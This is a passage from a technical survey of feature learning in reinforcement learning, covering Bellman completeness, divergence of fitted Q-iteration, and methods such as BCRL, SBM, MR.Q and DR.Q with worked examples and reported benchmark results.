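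Features that can express the true values need not be complete. The diverging feature (1, 2) can express the true values of 0, yet it is not complete. An agent can also find the right values without completeness. The single hand-built feature that repaired the worst-case example, equal to each state's true value, is not complete. The backup of w times that feature gives B a value of 1 − w, while any multiple of the feature gives B a value of 0, so the two agree only when w = 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) distinguishes two general requirements. The features must be able to express the true value function, and repeated backups and fits must converge. Completeness guarantees the first and, with exact fits, the second, but a problem can meet both without it.

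Adding a feature can destroy completeness, even though it ordinarily cannot worsen the best available fit. Consider an environment with three states, where state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads back to itself, with zero rewards and γ = 0.9. A single feature equal to 1 everywhere is complete, because the backup of any constant function is another constant. With a second feature that is 1 only in state 3, the agent can express the values (0, 0, 10), whose backup is (0, 9, 9). But the two features always give states 1 and 2 the same value, so with equal data from each state the best fit is (4.5, 4.5, 9), which is off by 4.5 at both of those states. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 only in state 2, makes the set complete again, because the agent can then represent any values, as it could with a table.

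Adding a feature lets the agent represent more functions, but it must then also represent the backups of those functions. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* that standard ways of enriching features, such as adding their products and powers, therefore do not ensure completeness. A wider network can lack completeness for the same reason.

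### Features from trained networks

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested whether features from successful agents avoid these problems in practice. They studied offline policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a given policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In each round, their main algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, uses the previous round's estimates to compute a target for every transition, then finds the weights that best fit all the targets.

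Their analysis assumes that some weights θ* give the true values. The error in the weights then follows the rule

new error = γL × old error + e

The matrix L compares the features in the data with the features at the next states, and e combines the effects of noise and regularisation. Over repeated rounds, the total error stays bounded if γL shrinks every error, but errors grow exponentially in any direction that γL stretches.

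With the feature (1, 2), L is 1.2 and γL is 1.08, so after 100 rounds the error is about 2,200 times its initial size. With the features (1, 0) and (3, 1), fitted Q-iteration converges although TD diverges, because an exact fit depends only on which functions the features can express, not on how the weights combine. A slowly updated target network makes TD behave like fitted Q-iteration, so it would help with the second set of features but not the first.

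Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that prevent exponential growth: completeness, and a small difference between the data and the situations that the target policy would encounter. The second condition requires that, in every direction, the average square of the next features be less than 1/γ² times that of the features in the data. For the feature (1, 2), the two averages are 4 and 2.5. Their ratio of 1.6 exceeds the limit, which is 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99.

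They first confirmed the analysis on artificial data, using 100 random features, γ = 0.99, and rewards chosen so that the features could express the true values exactly. The data also covered every direction of the feature space. The error still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 data points than with 100.

The main tests used six control tasks from OpenAI Gym: CartPole, MountainCar, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each task, Wang and colleagues trained an agent online and used its final policy as the target policy. The features were the activations in the last hidden layer of the same agent's value network. The researchers recorded a million transitions from the target policy, then added data from other policies without removing any of the original.

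Besides fitted Q-iteration, they tested least-squares TD (LSTD), which computes the TD solution in a single step, so its error cannot compound over rounds. The error still grew as they added transitions from a random policy. For comparison, the average true value of the test states was about 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d.

| Random transitions added | LSTD error in Hopper | LSTD error in Walker2d |
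|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Fitted Q-iteration also generally became less accurate with more random data. Another test used a million transitions from one of four weaker policies instead of the random data, and in some cases the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The error in the target policy's estimated value was smaller than the true gap in value between the target and weaker policies in only 5 of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, and four of those were in HalfCheetah. In nine combinations, the error exceeded 1,000.

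These results are striking because the conditions were favourable. At least a third of the data always came from the target policy, and Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strength that gave the lowest true error, which is impossible in a real offline problem. However, they could not check whether the features met the theoretical conditions. A network trained mostly on its own agent's experience may give poor features for the states that a random policy visits, so part of the error may come from features that cannot express the right values for those states. The experiment with artificial data rules out this explanation only for the random features it used.

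### When good features are not enough

Several lower bounds show that, without better features, no algorithm can avoid the growth in error in every case. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the data an agent needs can grow exponentially with the planning horizon, the number of steps it must look ahead, even when its features are good in the usual sense of approximating the right quantities well. The result covers agents that learn values, policies or models of the environment, and it holds even when only the reward function is unknown. Supervised learning is efficient under the same assumptions when the data distribution is fixed, so it is not the source of the difficulty.

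Ruosong Wang, Foster and Kakade later proved a related bound for offline evaluation. Chang and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that every algorithm requires exponentially many samples on some problem, even when the features can express the target policy's values exactly and the data cover every direction of the feature space. Amortila and colleagues extended the result from fixed-length tasks to discounted ones.

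The recursion for fitted Q-iteration shows roughly where the exponential comes from. Suppose each step back in time multiplies an error by 1.08. Noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent needs 1.08², or about 1.17, times as much data to cancel the growth from one more step. For 100 steps, it needs almost 5 million times as much. The lower bounds are stronger than this calculation because they apply to every algorithm, but they are worst-case results, so they show that hard problems exist without showing how often an agent would meet one.

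### Learning complete features for one policy

If the ability to express the right values is not enough, an agent can try to learn features that are complete as well. Chang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, completeness is equivalent to two linear relations. Some matrix M must turn the current features into the discounted average of the next ones, and some vector ρ must turn them into the reward:

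Mφ(s, a) = γE[φ(s′, a′)]

ρ·φ(s, a) = r(s, a)

BCRL trains a network to make both relations hold as closely as possible. It minimises an ordinary prediction loss instead of searching over every expressible value function.

When transitions are random, training on the prediction loss alone would favour features with predictable outcomes over features that are closed. If a feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1 at the next state, its average is 0, and even a perfect prediction of that average leaves a squared error of 1. In the theoretical version of their method, Chang and colleagues train a second model to estimate this unavoidable error and subtract it from the loss. Their practical version omits the correction and treats each action as if it had a single outcome.

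BCRL also rewards features that vary in many directions over the data. The reward is the logarithm of the determinant of the features' covariance matrix, which is large only when the features vary appreciably in every direction. Without it, the network could make the transition loss small by shrinking its features or making them redundant, and the data would then do little to determine some of the weights.

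The test used images from four simulated robot tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite: Finger Turn Hard, Cheetah Run, Quadruped Walk and Humanoid Stand. The data for each task were 100,000 transitions from a policy that scored about a quarter as much as the target policy. Chang and colleagues learned the features, froze them, and then ran a linear version of fitted Q-iteration. They repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

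BCRL's estimates were more accurate than those from CURL and SPR, two popular ways to train features. CURL learns to recognise altered versions of the same input, and SPR predicts future features. Neither requires the next features to be a linear function of the current ones. On some tasks, the errors with CURL and SPR features grew exponentially over the rounds, while those with BCRL features never did.

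To test whether poor coverage explained the difference, Chang and colleagues added 100,000 transitions from the target policy, so that the data included everything the policy would normally encounter, and removed BCRL's variation term. CURL and SPR features still diverged, and BCRL still did better. In separate tests, each on a single task, removing the variation term made the estimates worse on Cheetah Run, and removing the completeness loss made them worse on Finger Turn Hard.

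This is the most direct evidence that learned features can prevent divergence, because the experiments tracked the error over repeated rounds rather than relying on task scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CURL and SPR, which were designed to supplement an agent's usual value loss but here had to produce features alone. BCRL had no clear advantage over fitted Q-evaluation, which refits a whole network in each round. The two were about equally accurate from the task's starting states, but BCRL was more accurate when the evaluation covered states throughout an episode.

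The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It multiplies the remaining completeness error by 4√c/(1 − γ)², where c is the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If c is 2 and γ is 0.99, the factor is about 57,000. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no value can exceed 100, and guaranteeing an estimate within 1 of the true value would require a completeness error below 0.00002.

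### Completeness when the policy changes

BCRL learns features for one known policy. An agent that is still improving its policy needs features that are closed under the backup in Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate at each next state. The inherent Bellman error measures how far a set of features is from this condition. To compute it, we find the smallest error with which the features can approximate the backup of each Q function they can express, then take the largest of these errors.

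If the inherent Bellman error were zero and the data were varied enough to determine every weight, each fit would reproduce the backup exactly, even for states and actions outside the data. Repeated exact backups converge to the optimal Q function, no matter how often the agent visits each state. As well as preventing divergence, this would stop the agent from oscillating or settling on a bad policy as it does in the five-state problems, because those failures come from fits that depend on the on-policy distribution.

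Such features are hard to find. Changing the weights can change which action has the highest estimate, so the features must be closed for many policies at once. Minimising the inherent Bellman error directly means searching for the features with the smallest error on the worst-case Q function, and measuring that error requires another search for the best fit. *Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical objective.

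Their method, SBM, alternates between ordinary Q-learning on the final layer's weights and training the features. To train the features, it draws many random weight vectors from around the current one and computes the backup of each resulting Q function. These backups form a matrix with one row per state-action pair and one column per weight vector. Complete features can express every column, and the matrix's singular vectors are a suitable choice of features. SBM trains the network towards those vectors with a loss based on power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading directions by multiplying by it repeatedly.

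This relation holds exactly only when the inherent Bellman error is zero. When there are too few features to achieve that, singular vectors only keep the error small, and Ghosh and Bellemare showed with the successor representation that a small error does not ensure stability. Nabati and colleagues leave the theory of the non-zero case to later work.

They tested SBM on 55 Atari games, with 100 million steps of training and ten runs for each setting. They added it to DQN and to R2D2, a stronger agent with memory. Each agent explored either by taking occasional random actions or by Thompson sampling, which draws a random weight vector before each episode and follows the policy it implies. The draws vary most in directions where the features have little data. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player. The nine games in the last column come from a set that Badia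 and colleagues identified in 2020 as particularly challenging, with rewards that are rare or depend on actions taken much earlier.

| Agent | Exploration | Mean score, all games | Median score, all games | Mean score, nine games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Random actions | 1.62 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| DQN with SBM | Random actions | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| DQN with SBM | Thompson sampling | 2.23 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
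| R2D2 | Random actions | 3.21 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| R2D2 with SBM | Random actions | 3.30 | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 with SBM | Thompson sampling | 3.53 | 1.37 | 0.61 |

With random actions, SBM raised the mean score only from 1.62 to 1.80 for DQN and from 3.21 to 3.30 for R2D2. Each score has a reported uncertainty between 0.12 and 0.24, so the gain for R2D2 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement appears only when SBM and Thompson sampling are combined.

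Further tests on DQN kept Thompson sampling and changed only how the features were learned. Features from the ordinary DQN loss gave a mean score of 1.73. A loss that directly minimised the squared error in expressing the sampled backups gave 1.82, and SBM gave 2.23. The direct loss and SBM have the same goal, so much of SBM's gain seems to depend on how the features are trained towards it. Removing the term that makes SBM's features orthogonal lowered its score only to 2.11.

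SBM took about 20 per cent more computing time and needed careful tuning of how widely it sampled the weights. It did worse than plain DQN in games that require precise control, such as Breakout. Nabati and colleagues attribute this to the exploration.

Thompson sampling uses the features to decide where to explore, so better features could raise scores by producing better data, without making the value estimates more stable. Nabati and colleagues report scores, but they don't report the inherent Bellman error of the learned features or how often training diverged or switched between policies.

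## Features trained to predict the next state and reward

If features are closed under the environment's dynamics, an agent can predict its next features from its current ones. Many deep agents train their features on this prediction, usually together with a prediction of the reward. Every recorded transition includes the reward and the next state, so the agent can learn from it without accurate value estimates. In this method, called self-prediction, the network's own features are the target. DeepMDP (2019) and SPR (2021) were early deep versions. Later agents use the same idea with different safeguards.

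### One training step

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called MR.Q to test a hypothesis about agents that learn a model of their environment. They suspected that such agents do well because of the features that the model produces, and that planning with the model adds little. MR.Q therefore learns a model but never plans with it. It processes a recorded transition as follows:

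1. A state encoder turns the state into 512 features, z_s.
2. A second encoder combines z_s with the action to produce another 512 features, z_sa.
3. A linear layer uses z_sa to predict the reward, whether the episode ends, and the features of the next state.
4. An older copy of the state encoder computes the features of the actual next state. These serve as the target, and no gradient passes through them.
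5. The Q network takes z_sa as its input and learns from rewards and bootstrapped estimates. Its errors change its own weights but not the encoders.

Suppose there are only two features. The agent predicts (0.4, 0.9) for the next state, and the older copy gives (0.5, 0.7). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the reward prediction is off by 0.4 and the termination prediction by 0.1, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01. MR.Q weights the feature error by 1 and the other two by 0.1, for a total of 0.067. The gradient of this total changes both encoders and the linear layer.

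MR.Q's reward loss treats prediction as classification over 65 possible values, spaced more widely as rewards get larger. If 0 and 1 are neighbouring values, a reward of 0.25 becomes a target of 75 per cent on 0 and 25 per cent on 1. MR.Q also predicts five steps ahead, feeding each set of predicted features back into the second encoder with the next recorded action.

MR.Q updates its encoders only once every 250 steps, in a burst of 250 updates. Between bursts, the Q network learns from fixed features, much as Liu and colleagues' agents did with frozen encoders. Each burst can still shift the Q estimates for every state at once. A separate policy network learns to choose actions with high Q values, so MR.Q has an actor-critic structure.

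### Why the features could collapse

An encoder that gave every state the same features would make the next features perfectly predictable. The reward loss discourages this, but only weakly when rewards are rare. If one step in 1,000 gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, an agent that always predicts 0.001 has an average squared error of only about 0.001.

The two-state problem from the discussion of divergence, where the feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, shows how the collapse happens. Both states lead to state 2, so the next feature value is always 2. The best linear prediction of it is 1.2 from state 1 and 2.4 from state 2, with a total squared error of 0.8. Halving both feature values cuts the error to 0.2, and setting them to zero removes it. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the features if the gradient passes through the target as well as the prediction.

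Stopping the gradient removes this shortcut. The target stays at (2, 2) during the update, so training raises the feature of state 1 and lowers that of state 2, in the proportions (0.8, −0.4). This change is perpendicular to the feature vector, because 1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.4) = 0. With very small steps, the vector therefore rotates without shrinking until it reaches about (1.58, 1.58). TD diverged with the original feature but is stable with this one, although the new feature no longer distinguishes the two states.

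Several features can't all become constant in this way. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) uses a result for linear networks whose predictor adapts much faster than the encoder. In these networks, the size of each feature and its overlap with every other feature, summed over all states, stay the same during training, so features that start out independent remain independent.

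Real networks do not meet these assumptions exactly, and stopping the gradient may not be enough. In *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained MR.Q on two difficult simulated robot tasks, Dog Run and Humanoid Run, with eight runs per setting. They tracked the features' stable rank, a measure of how many directions they vary in. Without layer normalisation, the rank fell rapidly and the agents failed to learn, even though MR.Q still used its older copy as the target. Adding layer normalisation prevented the collapse.

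Layer normalisation excludes the all-zero vector, but collapse is still possible because every state could have the same normalised vector. The experiment shows that layer normalisation helps training avoid that outcome on these tasks. Ma and colleagues measured collapse and return, but not whether updates damaged the estimates for other states.

### From linear predictions to linear values

Fujimoto and colleagues start from an argument that Parr and colleagues published in 2008. It uses the two linear relations behind BCRL, here without the discount: a vector w_r turns the current features into the expected reward, and a matrix W turns them into the expected next features. Each further multiplication by W looks one step further ahead, so the value is linear in the features, with weights

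w = w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …

The Krylov features that solved Young and Sutton's worst-case example show how this works. The first feature is the reward, so the reward weights are (1, 0). The first feature at the next step equals the current second feature, so Ww_r = (0, 1), and every later term is zero. With no discounting, the sum is (1, 1), the same weights that the agent learned from the left path.

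Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with fixed features, the sum computed from the best-fitting w_r and W gives the same weights as the fixed point of TD, even when the predictions are not exact. A linear model therefore cannot make up for bad features. In the two-state problem, γW is 1.08, so unless the reward weight is zero, each term in the sum is larger than the last and the model's values also grow without limit.

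Fujimoto and colleagues also bound the value error by the prediction errors:

value error ≤ [reward error + largest weight × total feature error] / (1 − γ)

The bound takes the worst case over all states and actions. It allows a value error of 51 when γ = 0.99, the largest weight is 1, reward predictions are exact and each of 512 features is off by 0.001. That is about half the largest possible value if rewards are at most 1 per step, so the bound is not very informative at this level of accuracy. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* that DeepMDP has a comparable bound.

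Training lowers the average error on recorded transitions, not the worst error over all states. It can therefore make the training loss small without improving predictions for states the agent avoids.

MR.Q also departs from the linear argument in two ways. First, the argument requires the next features to include the next action, but that action depends on the policy, which keeps changing, so MR.Q predicts only the features of the next state. To predict another step, it must combine those features with an action in a non-linear encoder, so predicting several steps is no longer repeated multiplication by W. Second, MR.Q uses an older copy of the encoder to produce its targets, which helps prevent collapse but removes the guarantee that training converges.

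A weaker guarantee still holds. If z_sa exactly determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next z_s, then some function of z_sa equals the true Q function of any policy that acts on z_s. States with identical features would then meet the strictest condition for state abstraction, so merging them would do no harm. But the Q network may still fail to find the right function, and states whose features are similar but not identical may still interfere with each other.

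### What prediction would change in the worst case

The original shared features in Young and Sutton's example can give zero prediction error on the path the agent takes. We can write the feature shared by B and E as (1, 0), the one shared by C and D as (0, 1), and the end of the episode as (0, 0).

| State | Features | Reward | Next features |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) |
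| C | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| E | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) |

An agent trained only on the left path sees B and D. Linear predictions fit both rows exactly, so the predictive loss is zero and does not change the encoder. The agent still estimates C at −1 and stays on the left.

The result changes if the replay buffer also contains old transitions from the right path. C and D then have the same features but lead to different next features, while B and E have the same features but different rewards. No prediction can fit all four rows, so the encoder can reduce the error only by separating the states. Value errors on the same data would also expose the conflict, but their targets change with the policy and the current estimates, while the rewards and next states do not.

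The buffer also supplies what the agent needs to learn C's value, so self-prediction, like the Krylov features, still needs some data from the right path. This conclusion comes from a calculation on a small example, and none of the experiments below tested it.

### How MR.Q performed, and which parts mattered

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with the same settings in 118 environments, with ten runs in each. The comparison agents included DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which simulate or plan with a learned model, and TD7, an earlier agent that learns similar features without predicting reward. They used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, as a general baseline.

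| Benchmark | Environments | Steps per run | MR.Q's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 5 | 1 million | Slightly behind TD7 |
| DeepMind Control, measurements | 28 | 500,000 | Highest |
| DeepMind Control, images | 28 | 500,000 | Highest |
| Atari | 57 | 2.5 million | Behind DreamerV3; ahead of PPO, DQN and Rainbow |

DreamerV3 used 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q on Atari. Comparing whole agents can't show how much the predictive losses contribute, because MR.Q also differs from the other agents in its value targets, data sampling and networks.

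The ablations, which change one part of MR.Q at a time, are more informative. The table shows the change in average score over five runs. A score of 1 corresponds to the performance of TD3 (a standard actor-critic agent) in Gym, the maximum of 1,000 points in DeepMind Control, and human performance in Atari. The Atari ablations ran for 1 million steps.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control, measurements | Control, images | Atari |
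|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictive losses; encoder learns from value errors | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Linear Q function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Next action included in the target | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.38 |
| Next action included, and gradient passes through the target | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| All three changes closest to the linear theory | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |
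| Non-linear predictor | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Squared error for rewards | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Prediction one step ahead only | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| One-step value targets | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |

The first row is the best evidence that predictive losses help. Removing them lowered the score on every benchmark, although on image-based control the score fell by only 70 points out of 1,000.

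The second row is evidence against the linear explanation. An agent with predictive features and a linear Q function did worse on all four benchmarks than an agent with a non-linear Q network and no predictive losses, so the features seem far from sufficient to express the values linearly. Fujimoto and colleagues note that a non-linear predictor brought no improvement, and suggest that an approximately linear relationship may matter more than extra capacity. It may also be that the linear predictor was already a good enough training signal.

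The non-linear Q network makes it harder to draw conclusions about interference, because even if z_sa separates two states well, the network's hidden layers can give them similar representations again. Ma and colleagues found that, even with a strong predictive encoder, large, conventionally trained Q networks performed much worse than smaller ones in most designs.

MR.Q normally adds up three recorded rewards before bootstrapping. Using only one (last row) lowered the Atari score almost as much as removing the predictive losses did, so better features are not the only source of MR.Q's scores. Fujimoto and colleagues reported only returns, so the ablations show that prediction improves performance but not whether it reduces harmful generalisation.

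*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) reports competitive returns in 80 environments for a nearly identical agent, but its results table does not include MR.Q.

### One agent for many tasks

When one agent learns several tasks together, states from different tasks also share a network. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains MR.Q in this setting and compares it with Newt, a recent agent that plans with a learned model. The benchmark has 200 tasks in ten groups, including robot control, manipulation and arcade games. Each agent receives a written instruction for the task, converted into 512 numbers.

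MR.Q matched or beat Newt in separate tests on each group, with 10 million steps and five runs. When a single agent learned all 200 tasks, MR.Q led early, with a normalised score of 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but their final scores were similar. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then trained both agents further on each of 28 tasks that neither had seen.

| Training on each new task | MR.Q | Newt |
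|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q outperformed the other agent on 17 of the 28 tasks. This suggests that its features transfer somewhat better, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with TD3, the algorithm it extends, giving TD3 the raw measurements and the instruction directly, without an encoder. MR.Q did better in three of the four groups they tested and about equally well in the fourth. But TD3 also matched or beat Newt in all four, so beating Newt does not require predictive features. Removing the encoder removes its layers and normalisation as well as the predictive losses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prediction.

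Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that MR.Q's features varied in more directions with the encoder than without it. With the encoder, 89 dimensions explained 95 per cent of the variation in one group of tasks and 66 did so in another, compared with 21 and 15 without it. Removing the encoder also left more units in the Q network inactive and raised the value loss. These results fit the claim that MR.Q makes better use of its network. But features that vary in many directions can still overlap in harmful ways, and a lower value loss can accompany a bad policy, as in the worst-case example. The paper discusses interference between tasks as a motivation but does not measure it.

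### Making the features more informative

Lyu and colleagues argue that predictive features are biased in two ways. The features may leave out information that connects a state and action to the next state, and the encoder may overfit to experience from early in training. Their agent, DR.Q, modifies MR.Q to address both.

The squared prediction error can be low even when the features lack information. If every feature is constant, the error is zero, but the current features provide no information about the next state. DR.Q therefore adds a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For each transition in a batch, this loss trains the predicted next features to be more similar to the actual next features than to the next features of the other transitions.

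With a batch of 256, constant features would make all 256 candidates equally similar, giving a loss of log 256, or about 5.55, which corresponds to no detectable information. Lowering the loss requires features that identify the right next state, so the loss directly discourages collapse. However, it treats every other transition in the batch as a mismatch, even when its next state behaves identically, so it may separate states that could safely share features.

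DR.Q samples transitions more often when they have large TD errors and less often as they get older, to reduce overfitting to early experience. If a transition's age-based weight fell by 0.1 per cent each time a new transition was added, it would be at about 37 per cent of its initial value after 1,000 additions. A minimum weight keeps old transitions in training. This minimum could matter in the worst-case example, where an agent that has settled on the left path has only old transitions from the right.

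Lyu and colleagues tested DR.Q on 73 continuous-control tasks, with ten runs per task and the same settings throughout. Its average score was 26.8 per cent higher than MR.Q's on image-based tasks. It scored 15.5 per cent higher than SimBaV2, another recent agent, on difficult dog and humanoid tasks, and 58.9 per cent higher than the agent FoG on humanoid tasks with dexterous hands.

In ablations on four tasks, removing InfoNCE generally lowered scores, especially when the state contained many irrelevant measurements. Removing either part of the sampling rule also tended to lower them. DR.Q still did poorly on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and neither DR.Q nor the methods it was compared with learned to make a humanoid run from images within the training budget. Lyu and colleagues base these comparisons on returns. The bias they describe also differs from harmful generalisation, since a feature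 can carry plenty of information about the next state and still let an update for one state worsen the value estimate for another.

### Self-prediction or reconstruction

An agent can instead predict the next observation, such as the pixels of the next image. Voelcker and colleagues call this observation reconstruction. They compared it with self-prediction both as an auxiliary task, where value errors also train the encoder, and alone, where value errors do not.

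The theory covers linear networks and a fixed policy. Reconstruction on its own learns the features that best predict the next observation as a whole. Self-prediction tends towards features whose expected next values are large multiples of their current values. The two sets of features can differ, and earlier work suggests that those from reconstruction are generally better when the reward is unknown.

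An example with an irrelevant background shows why adding the value loss changes the comparison. Suppose three background features have expected next values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 times their current values, so the first is constant. For a feature that matters for the reward, the factor is 0.5. The foreground and background move independently, and transitions are symmetric, so training with either loss favours the same features. If the network has room for only three features, it learns the background ones under both losses.

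Once value errors also train the encoder, they push it towards the feature with a factor of 0.5. Self-prediction does not counteract this, because a linear predictor can multiply that feature by 0.5 and make no error. Reconstruction pushes the encoder back towards the feature with a factor of 0.8, because losing that feature makes the next observation harder to predict. Its contribution to the prediction is proportional to 0.8², or 0.64, compared with 0.5², or 0.25, for the feature that would replace it.

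Voelcker and colleagues prove this more generally. Under their assumptions, combining self-prediction with TD gives a stationary point with no value error. With reconstruction, features that matter for the reward but not for the observation as a whole can rule out such a point. They leave open whether training with self-prediction would converge to the point with no value error.

They then tested DQN agents on the five MinAtar games, with 30 runs per setting.

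| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary task | Self-prediction better than reconstruction in three of five games; neither did worse than plain DQN |
| Alone | Reconstruction clearly better; self-prediction learned nothing useful in several games |
| Observations scrambled by a random matrix | All agents did much worse; self-prediction recovered more in two games |
| Random noise added | Small advantage for self-prediction in some games |
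| Two copies of another game added | No clear advantage for any method; several agents learned nothing |

The theory correctly predicted that self-prediction would work better as an auxiliary task than alone. It was less accurate for scrambled observations, which, according to the theory, should not affect self-prediction in a linear network with very small updates. It also failed to predict that reconstruction would do much better alone than as an auxiliary task in Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards.

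The last row of the table shows the most serious failure of self-prediction as a way to ignore distractions. The added games follow regular rules, so their next states are partly predictable, and a loss that favours predictable features does not train the network to discard them. Random noise, which cannot be predicted, was easier to ignore.

MR.Q's good results are consistent with the poor results for self-prediction alone. Neither method trains its encoder on value errors, but MR.Q also predicts rewards, and the reward loss trains its encoder to keep features that matter for the task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, self-prediction also explained much of the success attributed to behavioural distances, again in agents that learned from other signals. Voelcker and colleagues measured only returns in their deep-network experiments, so the advantage in three games may have come from faster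 learning, better data or less interference.

### When a better critic leads to a worse policy

Better value predictions can also change which data the agent collects. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) investigated this in PPO and two related algorithms, PPG and DCPG, all of which use a critic that estimates V(s). The main tests used Procgen, a set of 16 games with many generated levels.

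The actor and critic may need different features. For example, consider an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a reward for accepting a good part or rejecting a defective one. If it always chooses correctly, the expected return depends on how many parts remain, not on whether the current part is defective. The smallest set of features that predicts V perfectly therefore does not distinguish good parts from defective ones, even though they require opposite actions. Features that predict Q must distinguish them, because the value of accepting or rejecting a part depends on whether it is defective.

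Garcin and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in PPO's features changed when the actor and critic had separate encoders instead of a shared one.

| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The state's value | +37% | +41% |
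| The action taken between two states | +23% | −48% |
| The next state's features | −96% | +324% |

Separate encoders also scored higher than a shared encoder in a network with four times as many parameters. The critic retained much more information about what comes next than the actor, which discarded most of it. Predicting the next features may therefore suit a critic better than an actor.

Auxiliary losses applied only to the critic affected the actor's features, even though the two had separate encoders. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic might have led the actor to extract different information from its observations, or it might have changed the policy so that the observations contained different information.

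The evidence from PPO supports the second explanation. Training the critic with MICo, a behavioural-distance loss, generally made the observations more informative about state values and next observations. But the share of the available value information that the actor's features kept did not change significantly. The critic influences the actor because PPO uses the critic's estimates to calculate whether each action turned out better than expected, and the result changes which actions the agent takes later.

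This shift in data generally lowered scores. Garcin and colleagues conclude that some objectives improve the critic's value predictions but may prevent the agent from reaching the optimal policy. This resembles the worst-case example, where exact values on the visited path kept the agent from the better path. The mechanism is different because the actor and critic here do not share features. The experiments also did not test whether an update for one state made another state's estimate less accurate.

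The effect also depends on what the actor learns. Adding MICo to PPO's critic lowered scores, and training the actor to predict how much better each action was than average made little difference. Using both raised scores sharply, and the observations then contained less information about value. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor's loss may cancel the critic's influence on data collection. They measured mutual information and return in on-policy agents, and left off-policy agents for later work.

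## Features trained on many value functions

A deep agent normally trains its encoder on value errors, with targets that come from the current policy. The features may therefore fit that policy's values well but the next policy's values poorly. One remedy is to train the same features to express many value functions at once. These can be the values of different policies under the real reward, or the values of a policy under artificial rewards. Each extra value function is an auxiliary task with its own weights in the final layer, and all the tasks share the encoder.

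### A feature that fits only one policy

Suppose rewards are undiscounted and an agent starts each episode by choosing between states X and Y. At X, one action earns 4 and the other earns 0, and both end the episode. Y gives a reward of −1 and leads to Z, where three actions earn 2, 3 and 6, and each ends the episode. The best plan is to go through Y and choose the action that earns 6, for a total of 5.

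The agent's first policy takes the 4 at X and the 2 at Z, so X, Y and Z are worth 4, 1 and 2. A single feature equal to these values fits them exactly with a weight of 1. If the policy then improves to take the 6 at Z, the values become 4, 5 and 6, and the agent should choose Y over X. But the feature is 4 at X and 1 at Y, so X still ranks higher with any positive weight. The table shows the closest fit to the new values, counting all three states equally.

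| Policies whose values the features express | Estimates of X, Y and Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The first policy | 6.3, 1.6 and 3.1 | X |
| The first policy, and one that takes the 3 at Z | 4, 5 and 6 | Y |
| The first policy, and one that takes the 0 at X | 4, 3.4 and 6.8 | X |

In the second row, the features are (4, 4) for X, (1, 2) for Y and (2, 3) for Z. Weights of (−3, 4) give the right values for all three states, although neither training policy took the 6. The two policies differ only at Z, so comparing their values shows that a better action there raises the values of Y and Z by the same amount. The representation also needs only two features, while a table would need three.

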